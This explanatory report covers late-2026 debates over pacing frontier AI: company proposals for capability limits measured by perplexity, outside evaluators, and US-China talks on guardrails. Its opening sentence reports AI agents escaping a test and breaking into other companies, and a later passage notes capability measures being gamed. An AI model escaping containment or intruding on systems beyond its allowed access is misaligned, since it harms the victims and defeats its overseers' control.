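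A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is that each company may prefer a slower race but loses business if it slows down alone. Countries face the same problem, which is why checks matter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a statement in which OpenAI offered to help develop tools for such checks.

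On 5 November, Lagarde said that AI companies were in many ways asking governments to "protect us from ourselves", according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (quotation translated). Companies can also benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

Amodei set out that plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He would let the American government block risky training runs, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposes a general pause. Such a wait could also help banks, but only if they were allowed to use the new model during it.

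On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could go beyond these limits only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower number. Perplexity would reflect gains from more efficient training, which a count of calculations would not.

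Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Developers could also respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which might make a model much better at hacking with little change in its perplexity. The companies agree that there should be limits but disagree on what to measure.

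Governments have done less. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after a summit in September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. This work would be a useful start even without a treaty, because verification methods need years of testing and neither country is likely to trust equipment that only the other has examined.

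Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement.
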